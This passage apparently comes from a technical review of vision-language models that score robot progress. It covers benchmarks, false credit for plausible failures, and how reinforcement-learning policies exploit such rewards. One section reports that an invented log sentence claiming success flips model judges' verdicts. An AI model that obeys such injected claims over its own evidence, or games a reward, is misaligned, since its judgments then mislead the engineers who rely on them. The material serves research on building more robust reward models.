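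On the team's own set of 54 recordings, the full method was better at telling good attempts from bad ones, scoring 0.67 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 0.44 for asking for percentages directly. It was slightly worse at producing scores that rise with time, with a VOC of 0.914 compared with 0.962 for the direct question. On a different benchmark, the full method scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, ahead of *Robometer*'s 0.648.

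The assessor works only from text, so a wrong description misleads it, as wrong captions did in ELLM. Small distances are also hard to put into words. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, each recording takes about 24 seconds and costs three or four cents, which is fast enough to score attempts for training. But the describer reads the whole video before writing anything, so the scores arrive too late to stop a robot during an attempt.

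In one of the team's examples, a robot must measure out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans but stops pouring at 14.8. The written definition of success requires the scale to show 16.0, and the final score is 92. That score is sensible as a measure of progress, since 14.8 is about 92% of 16, but an engineer who counts everything above 90 as a success would record this failure as a success.

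## Where do progress estimates mistake the look of success for success?

In recordings of experts, a score that only tracks elapsed time can look like a measure of progress. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a test that uses videos in which elapsed time, the robot's movements and the state of the task do not change together.

The test contains 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots were of five types, three with one arm and two with two arms. Trained policies controlled them, so nobody staged the failures. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt. Each camera's recording counts as a separate video, and so does a recording paired with a narrower instruction. There were therefore far fewer attempts than videos, under 220 judging by the proportions in the paper.

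For each task, the team listed the conditions that earn credit, such as a book standing on the shelf, and specified whether the robot loses the credit if the condition stops holding. Annotators marked when a robot met or lost a condition, and a program turned the marks into a score over time that, unlike t/T, can go down.

### Four ways a video can mislead

The team grouped the most revealing videos into four contrasts. For each, the paper shows how nine models scored one attempt.

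| What the videos separate | Example | How the models scored it |
|---|---|---|
| A motion and its effect | A robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water | Six of the nine kept or raised their scores afterward |
| A successful placement and the correct one | A robot releases a product into the wrong basket | Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress, and only one model ended near zero |
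| Achieving a result and keeping it | A robot puts a book on a shelf, then sweeps the book and the shelf off the table | Five dropped to 0.05 or below, and two ended higher than before |
| What happened and what the camera shows | A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera sees only the drawer's front | Claude Opus 5.5 ended at 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera |

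In the drawer example, the model was partly right to give the wrist-camera view a low score, because it couldn't see the placement. But it might also give 0.04 to a robot that never opened the drawer. As the team ran them, none of the 27 evaluators in the study could answer that a view didn't show enough to judge, and over a third of the videos give only partial or insufficient evidence.

The other three kinds of case are rare in ordinary recordings, so the team had to collect them. A test on a random sample of attempts would contain few wrong baskets, so a model that always overlooked them could still score well.

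### Detecting when progress falls

The main measurement is whether the model's score moved in the same direction as the labeled score in each second when the labeled score changed. The labeled score changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes (9.8%) were decreases.

Precision is the share of a model's reported falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that it reported. The F1 score combines them:

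F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video, had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.244, for an F1 of 0.366. No model working from a single camera did better. The table lists the F1 for falls beside VOC, which Liang and colleagues computed from the scores instead of their ranks, and only on successful attempts.

| Evaluator | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
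|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, ignoring the video | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.146 | 0.492 | 0.225 |
| GVL, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
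| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B, a model trained to grade attempts from 1 to 5, had one of the highest VOCs among the specialized models and the lowest F1 for detecting falls in progress. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so its output stayed the same on 73% of them. Most other specialized models instead reported falls that didn't happen. The typical one did so on a quarter of the changes in which progress was rising.

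A program that always answered "falling" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, which gives an F1 of about 0.18. Five of the 18 specialized models the team tested with one camera scored lower.

The results also depended on how the researchers posed the question. When general-purpose models saw only two neighboring frames and had to choose between better and worse, all seven reported more of the real falls but also more false ones. The best F1 with this method was 0.340, again from GPT-6.1 Sol. With three synchronized cameras instead of one, the same model's F1 rose from 0.348 to 0.514 on a subset of 205 clips. The limit of below 0.4 therefore applies to these models with one camera, but not to every setup.

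The low scores are also partly due to the labels. The program gives a robot temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails, which accounts for about half of the 1,702 falls in the labeled score. If a robot carries a flower toward a vase and misses, the labeled score rises during the carry and falls afterward. A cautious model could reasonably give no credit for the carry, but it would then miss both the rise and the fall.

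### Why a wrong basket is harder than a drop

When a robot drops a cup, a model can recognize the setback without knowing the task. But when a robot puts a product in the wrong basket, the grasp, the carry and the release all look right. The model can detect the mistake only by comparing the basket with the instruction.

The general-purpose models' results fit this explanation. For each kind of mistake, Liang and colleagues compared how often a model reported lost progress afterward with how often it did so overall. After a drop or a failed release, every general-purpose model reported lost progress more often than usual, by 10 to 36 percentage points. After a placement in the wrong destination, none exceeded its usual rate by more than 4 points. Given the whole video, these models detected between 0% and 6% of the wrong placements. Some specialized models did better, with Robometer 19 points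 above its usual rate, but none detected more than half. Only 54 losses of progress came from wrong placements, so the percentages are rough.

Another comparison suggests that general-purpose models do take the instruction into account. It used video of moments when a robot had finished one part of a task, such as one of several objects. Each model scored the same video twice, once under the full instruction and once under a narrower instruction that the robot had already completed. General-purpose models gave the narrower instruction the higher score in 68% to 90% of cases. The four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialized model that compares pairs of frames, did so in only 29% to 38%.

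General-purpose models therefore use the instruction to work out how much of the task remains. They seem worse at using it to check a detail in the picture, such as which of two baskets the product went into.

### Ranking whole attempts

The same models were much better at choosing between finished attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol's highest final score was the most complete in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. Among all attempts, the tenth with the highest final scores from Robometer were all full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward's top tenth was 93% successes, even though the model missed nearly all the falls.

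A model can probably do this without detecting when things went wrong, because the end of a video often shows whether the book is on the shelf. Engineers can use such scores now to select good recordings for training, but they can't rely on them to stop a robot at the moment it makes a mistake.

The choice of model still matters. To measure false credit directly, the team counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the groups on missing effects and broken instructions got a final score at least as high as the median for full successes at the same task.

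| Evaluator | Failed attempts with a success-level score |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

VLAC-Cut was the best specialized model at detecting falls with one camera, yet it gave success-level scores to half of the falls. The result for TOPReward may be unfair because the study appears to have used the method's stretched scores, which work only within a single video.

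### Agreement with human evaluators

People care about more than whether a task gets completed. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, GVL using GPT-5, and an earlier version of Robo-Dopamine. For every two attempts at a task that received different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model ranked them in the same order as the evaluators had.

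The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to 52% to 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

In one example, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. It lifted the lid but knocked it into the bowl on the way to the table, and all three models gave the attempt high scores. In another example, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

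Part of the disagreement may come from the researchers ranking attempts by the sum of their scores over the whole video, which favors slow attempts. In an invented example with one score per second, a ten-second success that rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 adds up to 5.5, while a twenty-second failure that stays at 0.4 adds up to 8. Summing doesn't explain the errors with the lid and the nuts, where the scores were too high while the mistake was happening.

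The team then put examples of failure into GVL's prompt, in three versions:

1. Written descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model had summarized from the evaluators' comments. These made little or no difference.
2. The same descriptions with videos of real failures. Accuracy improved by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use.
3. Descriptions, videos and a score for every moment of the failed attempt. Accuracy improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

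For the third version, the team had GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. The examples came from tasks that people had already graded, so the experiment doesn't show how much an example of failure at one task helps with another.

### Mistakes that the robot corrects

A robot can also make a mistake and recover, and a good progress score should fall and then rise again when that happens. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) released 3,156 recordings of one type of robot doing two jobs: handling parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the frames in which something went wrong, such as a grasp that closed on nothing or a dropped object. Mistakes occurred in 263 recordings, and all 3,156 ended in success.

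The researchers trained two models on these labels, their own REMORA and the earlier SARM, and both estimated progress closely. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points and SARM's was 3.5, though SARM's scores followed the order of the labels slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.978, against 0.959 for REMORA). On parcels the errors were 1.1 and 1.8 points, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, so these results are almost no evidence about recovery.

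REMORA does better on the bottle task because of how it handles uncertainty. It estimates a probability for each level of progress, and a confusing image may look like either 20% or 70% complete. The median or average can then fall at an unlikely value between the two. REMORA picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate. When Wang and colleagues used the median instead, the average error on bottles rose to 6.0 points.

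The labels measure how long a mistake lasted more than how serious it was. During a mistake, labeled progress falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. If the robot is 60% done and gaining half a point per frame, a mistake lasting 30 frames lowers the label to 45%, whether the gripper closed on air or dropped the bottle. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a model gives false credit to a failed attempt. It does show that models trained on labeled setbacks at one task can track setbacks at that task.

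### What could cause the false credit?

In RRM-Bench-1K and in Tian and colleagues' comparison, the models received an instruction and a video, but no text saying that the robot had succeeded. The watering can, lid and shelf examples were therefore misleading because the videos resembled successful ones. In a sentence such as "I can vacuum that up for you", the wording makes an infeasible action seem reasonable. The wrong basket example falls between these cases, because the video looks fine but does not match the instruction.

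Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors. The model may not perceive the detail that matters, may be biased toward predicting success, may have trained mostly on successful recordings, or may rely more on language priors than on the image. A single wrong score rarely shows which cause is responsible. For example, a model that scores a delivery to the wrong basket as a success may have failed to identify the basket, may have predicted a correct delivery because the robot was carrying a product, or may have learned from demonstrations to associate an opening gripper with success. The more useful experiments change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

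### Weak perception

Extra cameras change only what the model can see, and they improved GPT-6.1 Sol's comparisons of pairs of frames on the 205 clips with three cameras. It improved even on clips where each camera alone showed enough to judge the task. Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at telling rises in progress from falls.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The models did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, no model scored above 0.60. Cropping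 the video to the region that decides the outcome improved the best model's score by about two points.

A poor camera angle can also make failure look like success. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a tray task in which the robot sometimes leaves an object hovering instead of setting it down. As the policy improved, the remaining failures became concentrated below the rim of the tray, where the fixed camera gave the judge the least evidence.

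Weak perception doesn't explain why errors should lean toward success, though. A model that can't see well should make mistakes in both directions.

### Expecting success

The 22 videos in RRM-Bench-1K that show none of the task are the best test of this, because they contain no progress for the model to perceive. Six of the seven general-purpose models still answered "closer to the goal" for 55% to 99% of the changes between neighboring frames, even though the prompt told them not to assume that later frames show more progress.

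But the prompt required them to choose between better and worse, with no option for "no change" or "can't tell". A model that guessed would have answered "better" about half the time, so 99% is strong evidence of optimism but 55% is not. When the same models saw the whole video and could repeat a score, they kept their scores nearly constant and raised them on at most 7.2% of the changes. Some of the apparent optimism therefore came from how the question was asked, but not all of it. SOLE-R1, VLAC-Cut and Flora-Rewarder could also leave their scores unchanged, and they still reported progress on 60% to 66% of the changes.

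Navasardyan and colleagues found that models judging finished attempts also tended to answer that the robot had succeeded when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning didn't help, since wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

A few published errors underrate success instead. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened a drawer. The same model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out the drawer, and to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there. Poor perception can explain the low score, since a model that simply expected success would have scored the opened drawer highly.

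### Training on successful recordings

Tian and colleagues favor this explanation, arguing that models never learn what to penalize without recordings of real failures. Their prompting experiment partly supports this, because real failure videos helped and written descriptions did not. But a failure video also shows the model where to look, so the gain could come from better perception.

They consider the objection that the models lack information people have, such as touch and sound, and reply that people judge these attempts accurately without it. That reply would be stronger if the people had seen only the recordings, but RoboArena's evaluators ran the trials themselves and may have noticed things that no camera recorded.

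This explanation doesn't easily account for general-purpose models, which weren't trained mainly on robot demonstrations but missed wrong placements more often than some specialized models did. Training on failures hasn't reliably solved the problem. VLAC-Cut's training included failures and recoveries, but it still gave false credit to half of the 34 failed attempts. In *FailBench*, the researchers could compare five specialized failure detectors with the models they were built from, and all five did worse. The failures used to train these detectors may have been too artificial, or too similar to one another, to help in other settings.

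None of these studies trained the same model with and without failures and compared the results. Wang and colleagues could have made this comparison by training REMORA without the marked mistakes, but they don't report doing so.

When a model mistakes a failure for a success, it is hard to tell whether it lacked examples or perceived the image poorly. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a small experiment with 20 images from a robot faucet-opening task. In ten of them, the arm is almost exactly where it would be after a success, but the faucet is untouched. Adding one image of the starting scene and one of a successful ending made the model's judgments substantially more accurate. The added images may have taught the model what success looks like, or they may have made the difference in the faucet easier to spot.

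### Language outweighing the image

A model can sometimes do well on a visual question without seeing the image. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) asked models to estimate the sizes of objects in photographs. On one of its two sets of images, no openly available model given the image did better than ChatGPT 5.5 given only the text. A model can do much of this task using what it has learned about typical sizes, but the study didn't involve robots or judgments of success.

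Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested whether text can override a robot video. They showed models short clips in which a robot was losing progress, and kept only the clips that a model judged correctly both as recorded and with the frames reversed. Without changing the frames, they then added a one-sentence claim, supposedly from the robot's log, that the robot was advancing the task. As a control, they used a sentence of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames.

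| Model | Clips | Verdict changed by the progress sentence | Verdict changed by the neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best model in RRM-Bench-1K at detecting falls, but also the most easily swayed. Gemini was affected least, and hardly at all on the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly.

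A specific claim of success could be more misleading than a general one. In one clip, a robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a blue plate, but the right arm never took the pen. Qwen judged the clip correctly until the log included a claim that the robot had transferred and placed the pen. Qwen then changed its verdict and cited the log. In 37 of 73 clips, at least one of up to eight such claims reliably changed Qwen's verdict, compared with 7 clips for unrelated log lines. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

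This shows that text can override what a model had already judged correctly from the frames. It doesn't explain the false credit in RRM-Bench-1K, where there was no log. Of the robot judges Zhao and Yang cite, they found only one that receives any text beyond the instruction, and that text describes a simulator's state. The instruction could still influence how a model interprets a video, which is why Memmel and colleagues hid it from their describer.

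Text that overrides the video is at least easy to guard against. When Zhao and Yang warned models that the log might be inaccurate and told them to judge from the frames, the progress sentence changed GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict in 1 clip instead of 32. The warning also made models respond less to correct logs. Zhao and Yang recommend leaving out the log when the question is about something the video should show.

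## What does a policy learn from a reward that credits plausible failures?

Models that judge robot videos overrate some failures, such as deliveries to the wrong basket in RRM-Bench-1K. These errors lower a judge's benchmark score slightly, but they can change what a robot does if the judge's scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy learns to do more of whatever earns reward, including the overrated failures.

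Suppose a robot has to put a mug on the upper shelf (the figures in this example are invented). A few attempts succeed. In some others, the robot puts the mug on the lower shelf, which looks much like success on video. In most, it never lifts the mug. The judge gives a reward of 1 to each attempt it classifies as a success and 0 to the rest.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | How often the judge credits it | Reward per 100 attempts | Share of all reward |
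|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (upper shelf) | 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 35% |
| Plausible failure (lower shelf) | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 31% |
| Other failure | 85% | 5% | 4.25 | 33% |

The judge's verdict is right on 91% of the attempts, but only about 35% of the reward goes to real successes. The other failures receive a third of the reward only because there are so many of them. Each one receives 0.05 on average, so training moves the policy away from them, but the policy can move toward either shelf.

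Suppose the policy could learn to put the mug on the lower shelf every time. It would earn 0.4 per attempt. If it keeps trying for the upper shelf and succeeds with probability q, it earns 0.9q, ignoring what its failed tries earn. Trying the real task pays more only when

0.9q > 0.4, or q > 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The policy currently succeeds 5% of the time, so its success rate would have to be about nine times higher before the task earned more reward than the lower shelf.

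The break-even point also depends on what failed tries earn. If each one earns 0.05, it drops to 41%. But if every failed try ends with the mug on the lower shelf, trying earns 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which is more than 0.4 for any q above zero. False credit is therefore most harmful when the plausible failure is easy to produce and doesn't lie on the way to success. The break-even point would also fall, to about 6%, if the judge credited 5% of lower-shelf attempts instead of 40%.

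### Why random errors do less harm

Compare a judge that gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, whatever the robot did. A success earns 0.8 on average and any failure earns 0.2, so a policy with success rate q earns

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This always rises with q because every kind of failure gets the same average reward, so the policy can increase its reward only by succeeding more often. The random judge makes more than twice as many mistakes as the judge in the mug example (20% against 9%), and the noise slows learning, but the judge still rewards the right behavior. Missing some successes is also fairly harmless, since a judge that credits 90% of them gives an average reward of 0.9 for a success instead of 1.

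A trained network tends to make the same mistake on similar videos rather than make random ones, so a policy that has received false credit once can receive it again.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these errors in three games: Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and a navigation task on a grid. They rewarded agents based on how closely their behavior matched a written instruction, using two reward models, one of them a variant of ELLM. Agents trained with the two models scored on average 41% and 49% lower than agents rewarded for seeing new things, and did no better in any game than agents with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to take a key and leave the room, agents got rewards all over the map, even for falling off cliffs. The researchers also note that Du and colleagues had tested ELLM in a simplified version of Crafter.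 In the original game, ELLM's agents did no better than agents that only looked for novelty.

Huang and colleagues compared false credit with missing credit by building a correct reward from the game's own data and damaging it in two ways. One version removed the reward from some of the places that should have it. The other kept all the correct rewards and added a one-time reward of 0.1 in other parts of the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a given percentage of the whole map covers many more places than the same percentage of the few that should have a reward.

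In their theoretical argument, they treat the added reward as an estimate of future reward. Overestimates raise the limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, while underestimates leave it unchanged. They acknowledge that their games give rewards very rarely, which may exaggerate the harm, and that credit for partly correct behavior can sometimes help an agent explore.

Their remedy rewards the policy only once for each instruction, and only when similarity is above a high threshold. The reward is smaller if the instruction has been triggering rewards often. With one of the reward models, this tripled the score on the grid task (from 12.4 to 37.5) and raised it by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter.

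### Paying for improvement

Engineers often add rewards for partial progress to the reward for finishing a task, a practice called shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how it can go wrong. An agent that gets a bonus for balancing while riding a bicycle to a goal may learn to ride in circles, because turning toward the goal risks a fall. If a soccer robot gets a bonus each time it reaches the ball, the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

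Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that avoids this. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds this to the original reward at every step:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 0 when the mug is on the table and 0.4 when it is in the gripper, and γ is 0.9. Picking the mug up pays 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36. Putting it back pays 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which counts as −0.36 because it comes one step later. The robot gains nothing by repeating the two movements. If it got 0.4 for each pickup and lost nothing for putting the mug down, it could collect rewards forever.

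Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and the added rewards come to

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is set to 0 when the attempt ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state). The policy can't change the first state, so the shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

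The guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong. If a video judge's progress score serves as Φ and scores the mug on the lower shelf at 0.9, the robot gains that credit during the attempt and loses it at the end. However, systems that use video judges often don't meet the conditions for this guarantee, so false credit can remain a problem.

One condition is that the original reward must depend on real success. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, used their model's scores as the only reward. If an engineer replaced that reward with F alone, every policy would earn the same total and the robot would learn nothing about the task. Without the final deduction, the robot would have something to learn, but the total would depend on the last frame's score, so the lower shelf would again earn a high reward.

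The reward must also be given for improvement in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of legged robots, compares this with giving the value of Φ itself as a reward at every step. Under that second rule, a robot that holds a mug just above the shelf for 50 steps, scoring 0.9 at each step, collects 45. A robot that holds it there for 5 steps, then puts it down for a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, collects 5.5.

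A video judge's score can also change while the state stays the same. GVL scores all the frames of a video together, so an early frame may get a different score once the video is longer. If the program adds one score for a frame and later subtracts a different one, the terms no longer cancel. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, explains that the 1999 result assumed a potential that doesn't change over time and that later work extended it to potentials that do. An engineer could apply this extension to a video judge by storing each score and subtracting the stored score at the next step.

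### Training the judge on relabeled successes

Shaping limits the damage from a bad score, but engineers can also try to make the score more accurate. *RoboReward* trains a judge to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5. A 1 means no visible change toward the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means everything is right.

Most robot recordings show successes, so the team made failures out of them. They took up to 1,200 recordings from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, and graded the originals 5. They then changed either the instruction or the video:

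- One set of language models wrote new instructions that the same video would fail or only partly fulfil. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would earn partial credit, since the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" would earn none.
- A program cut videos off early, so that the robot had not yet finished.

Another model rejected examples whose grades didn't fit. The team also added real successes and failures from RoboArena, converting the human evaluators' scores into grades. The training set had 45,072 examples and the test set had 2,831, and no instruction appeared in both. People checked every grade in the test set.

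The team tested 22 models, including its own two, and measured each one's mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Rank | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the model RoboReward 8B started from | 7 | 0.892 |
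| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The mean error also treats overrating and underrating alike. A judge that grades each of eight attempts one point too low has a mean error of 1. So does a judge that gives a 5 to two complete failures and grades the other six attempts correctly, but this second judge would give a policy the full reward for failing.

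To test whether the artificial failures mattered, the team retrained the 4B model without them. Its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, worse than the 1.032 it had before any robot training, apparently because the remaining training data were mostly successes. Removing only the shortened videos raised the error to 1.075.

On the RoboArena part of the test, where all the failures are real, the error barely changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). The researchers conclude that real failures from one type of robot aren't varied enough. But the rest of the test came from the same relabeling process as the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning how that process makes failures.

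### Does a more accurate judge train a better robot?

RoboReward tested this by taking versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, along with the untrained model, and using each to train policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. The policies were diffusion policies, networks that turn random numbers into a movement by refining them step by step. The training method, DSRL, leaves the network unchanged and learns which random numbers to start from. More accurate reward models led to higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83. A judge trained to give progress scores also worked much better as a reward than one trained to answer only whether the attempt had succeeded.

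They then trained a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the models' mean errors, but two automatic judges are weak evidence for a general rule. The paper calls Gemini's effect on the drawer task minimal, which understates a rise from two successes in 20 to nine. The human reward was success or failure, while the models graded from 1 to 5, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

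### When success and false success rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a robot does the right thing to the wrong object, which success rates don't show. In its main simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer at least 20 millimeters further. The task requires opening the middle drawer 54 millimeters, so the mistake is easier than the task.

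The researchers trained copies of the same diffusion policy, each with a different reward. The control reward was the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open, which can't confuse the two drawers because it involves no camera or language model. They classified every test attempt from simulator data that the reward models never received. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes from these rates in percentage points.

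| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

An engineer who tracked only success would conclude that all three rewards worked. The learned rewards had also passed the usual check, in which a randomly chosen success got a higher Robometer score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But only about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and most of the others were obvious. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

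To explain why both outcomes rose, they use a standard result about training that rewards a policy but penalizes it for moving far from its starting behavior. The best policy under that trade-off changes the probability of each attempt τ according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(τ) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to be higher than the reward for success.

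Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type and 1/β were 2, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-object failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Training replaces attempts that look bad with ones that look good, some of which open the wrong drawer.

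With a weaker penalty, the type of outcome with the very highest scores can instead come to dominate, and if that type is a plausible failure, the success rate falls. This happened in some of the team's runs with a simpler training method that only chose among 24 fixed sets of random starting numbers.

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can be used to make predictions before training. Luo and colleagues did this for a task in which a robot stacks a red cube on a block while a second cube lies nearby. Their starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common only when a similar red decoy was in the higher-scoring position.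 In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements they tested, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%.

The policies for the drawer task behaved similarly on a real arm, with 120 trials for each group. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the 95% interval ran from about 4 to 25 points.

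The researchers also changed the reward so that moving an unnamed object earned nothing. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. If an attempt had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed an unchanged cabinet. Training with this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points. This method requires a simulator because a program can't reset the objects in a real kitchen this way.

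Their check is easier to apply elsewhere. Engineers let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the plausible failures by hand, and compare the judge's average score for those failures with its average for the attempts that the failures could replace. The team used this comparison to predict the outcomes of its nine main studies and was right each time, though it made two of the predictions after training. The check works only for failures that someone thought to label. The studies covered two simulated tasks, both with a known decoy, and a robot in a real kitchen may find a plausible failure that nobody anticipated.

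### Can both results be right?

RoboReward's correlation suggests that a more accurate judge trains a better policy, while in CriticHack a judge that looked accurate trained a policy to make more mistakes of one kind. The results are compatible because the correlation concerns the success rate, which rose in the drawer task too. It rose by 13.9 points with the simulator's record and 5.9 points with RoboReward 8B, as we'd expect if a better reward teaches the task better. The RoboReward experiments didn't report whether the remaining failures involved the wrong object. The success rate would be the same if some failed attempts at the monkey task had put a different toy on the towel.

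The reward models behind the correlation were also mostly versions of a single model, from untrained to well trained. Over such a wide range, average accuracy is likely to track learning, but it is less informative for comparing two good reward models with different weaknesses. In CriticHack's simpler drawer runs, Robometer's ability to separate successes from wrong-object failures had almost no correlation (0.10) with how much those failures increased. The gap between the failures' average score and the average for all attempts predicted the increase much better (0.80).

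*Robometer* shows the effect of false credit by comparing two reward models used to train a policy on a real robot arm. On the simpler task, the policy started at 20% success and reached 55% with RoboReward 4B and 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer. RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object, and because the system treated a top score as a sign that the task was finished, it also ended those attempts early. Without Robometer for comparison, RoboReward's gain on the simpler task would have looked like a good result.

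In the same tests, the policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object, the opposite of what happened in the drawer task. The stacking results show that the same reward can encourage or discourage this mistake, depending on how it scores the mistakes a particular policy makes. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time also can't have many wrong-object failures, while the drawer policies still failed about three quarters of the time.

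### Selecting attempts instead of optimizing the score

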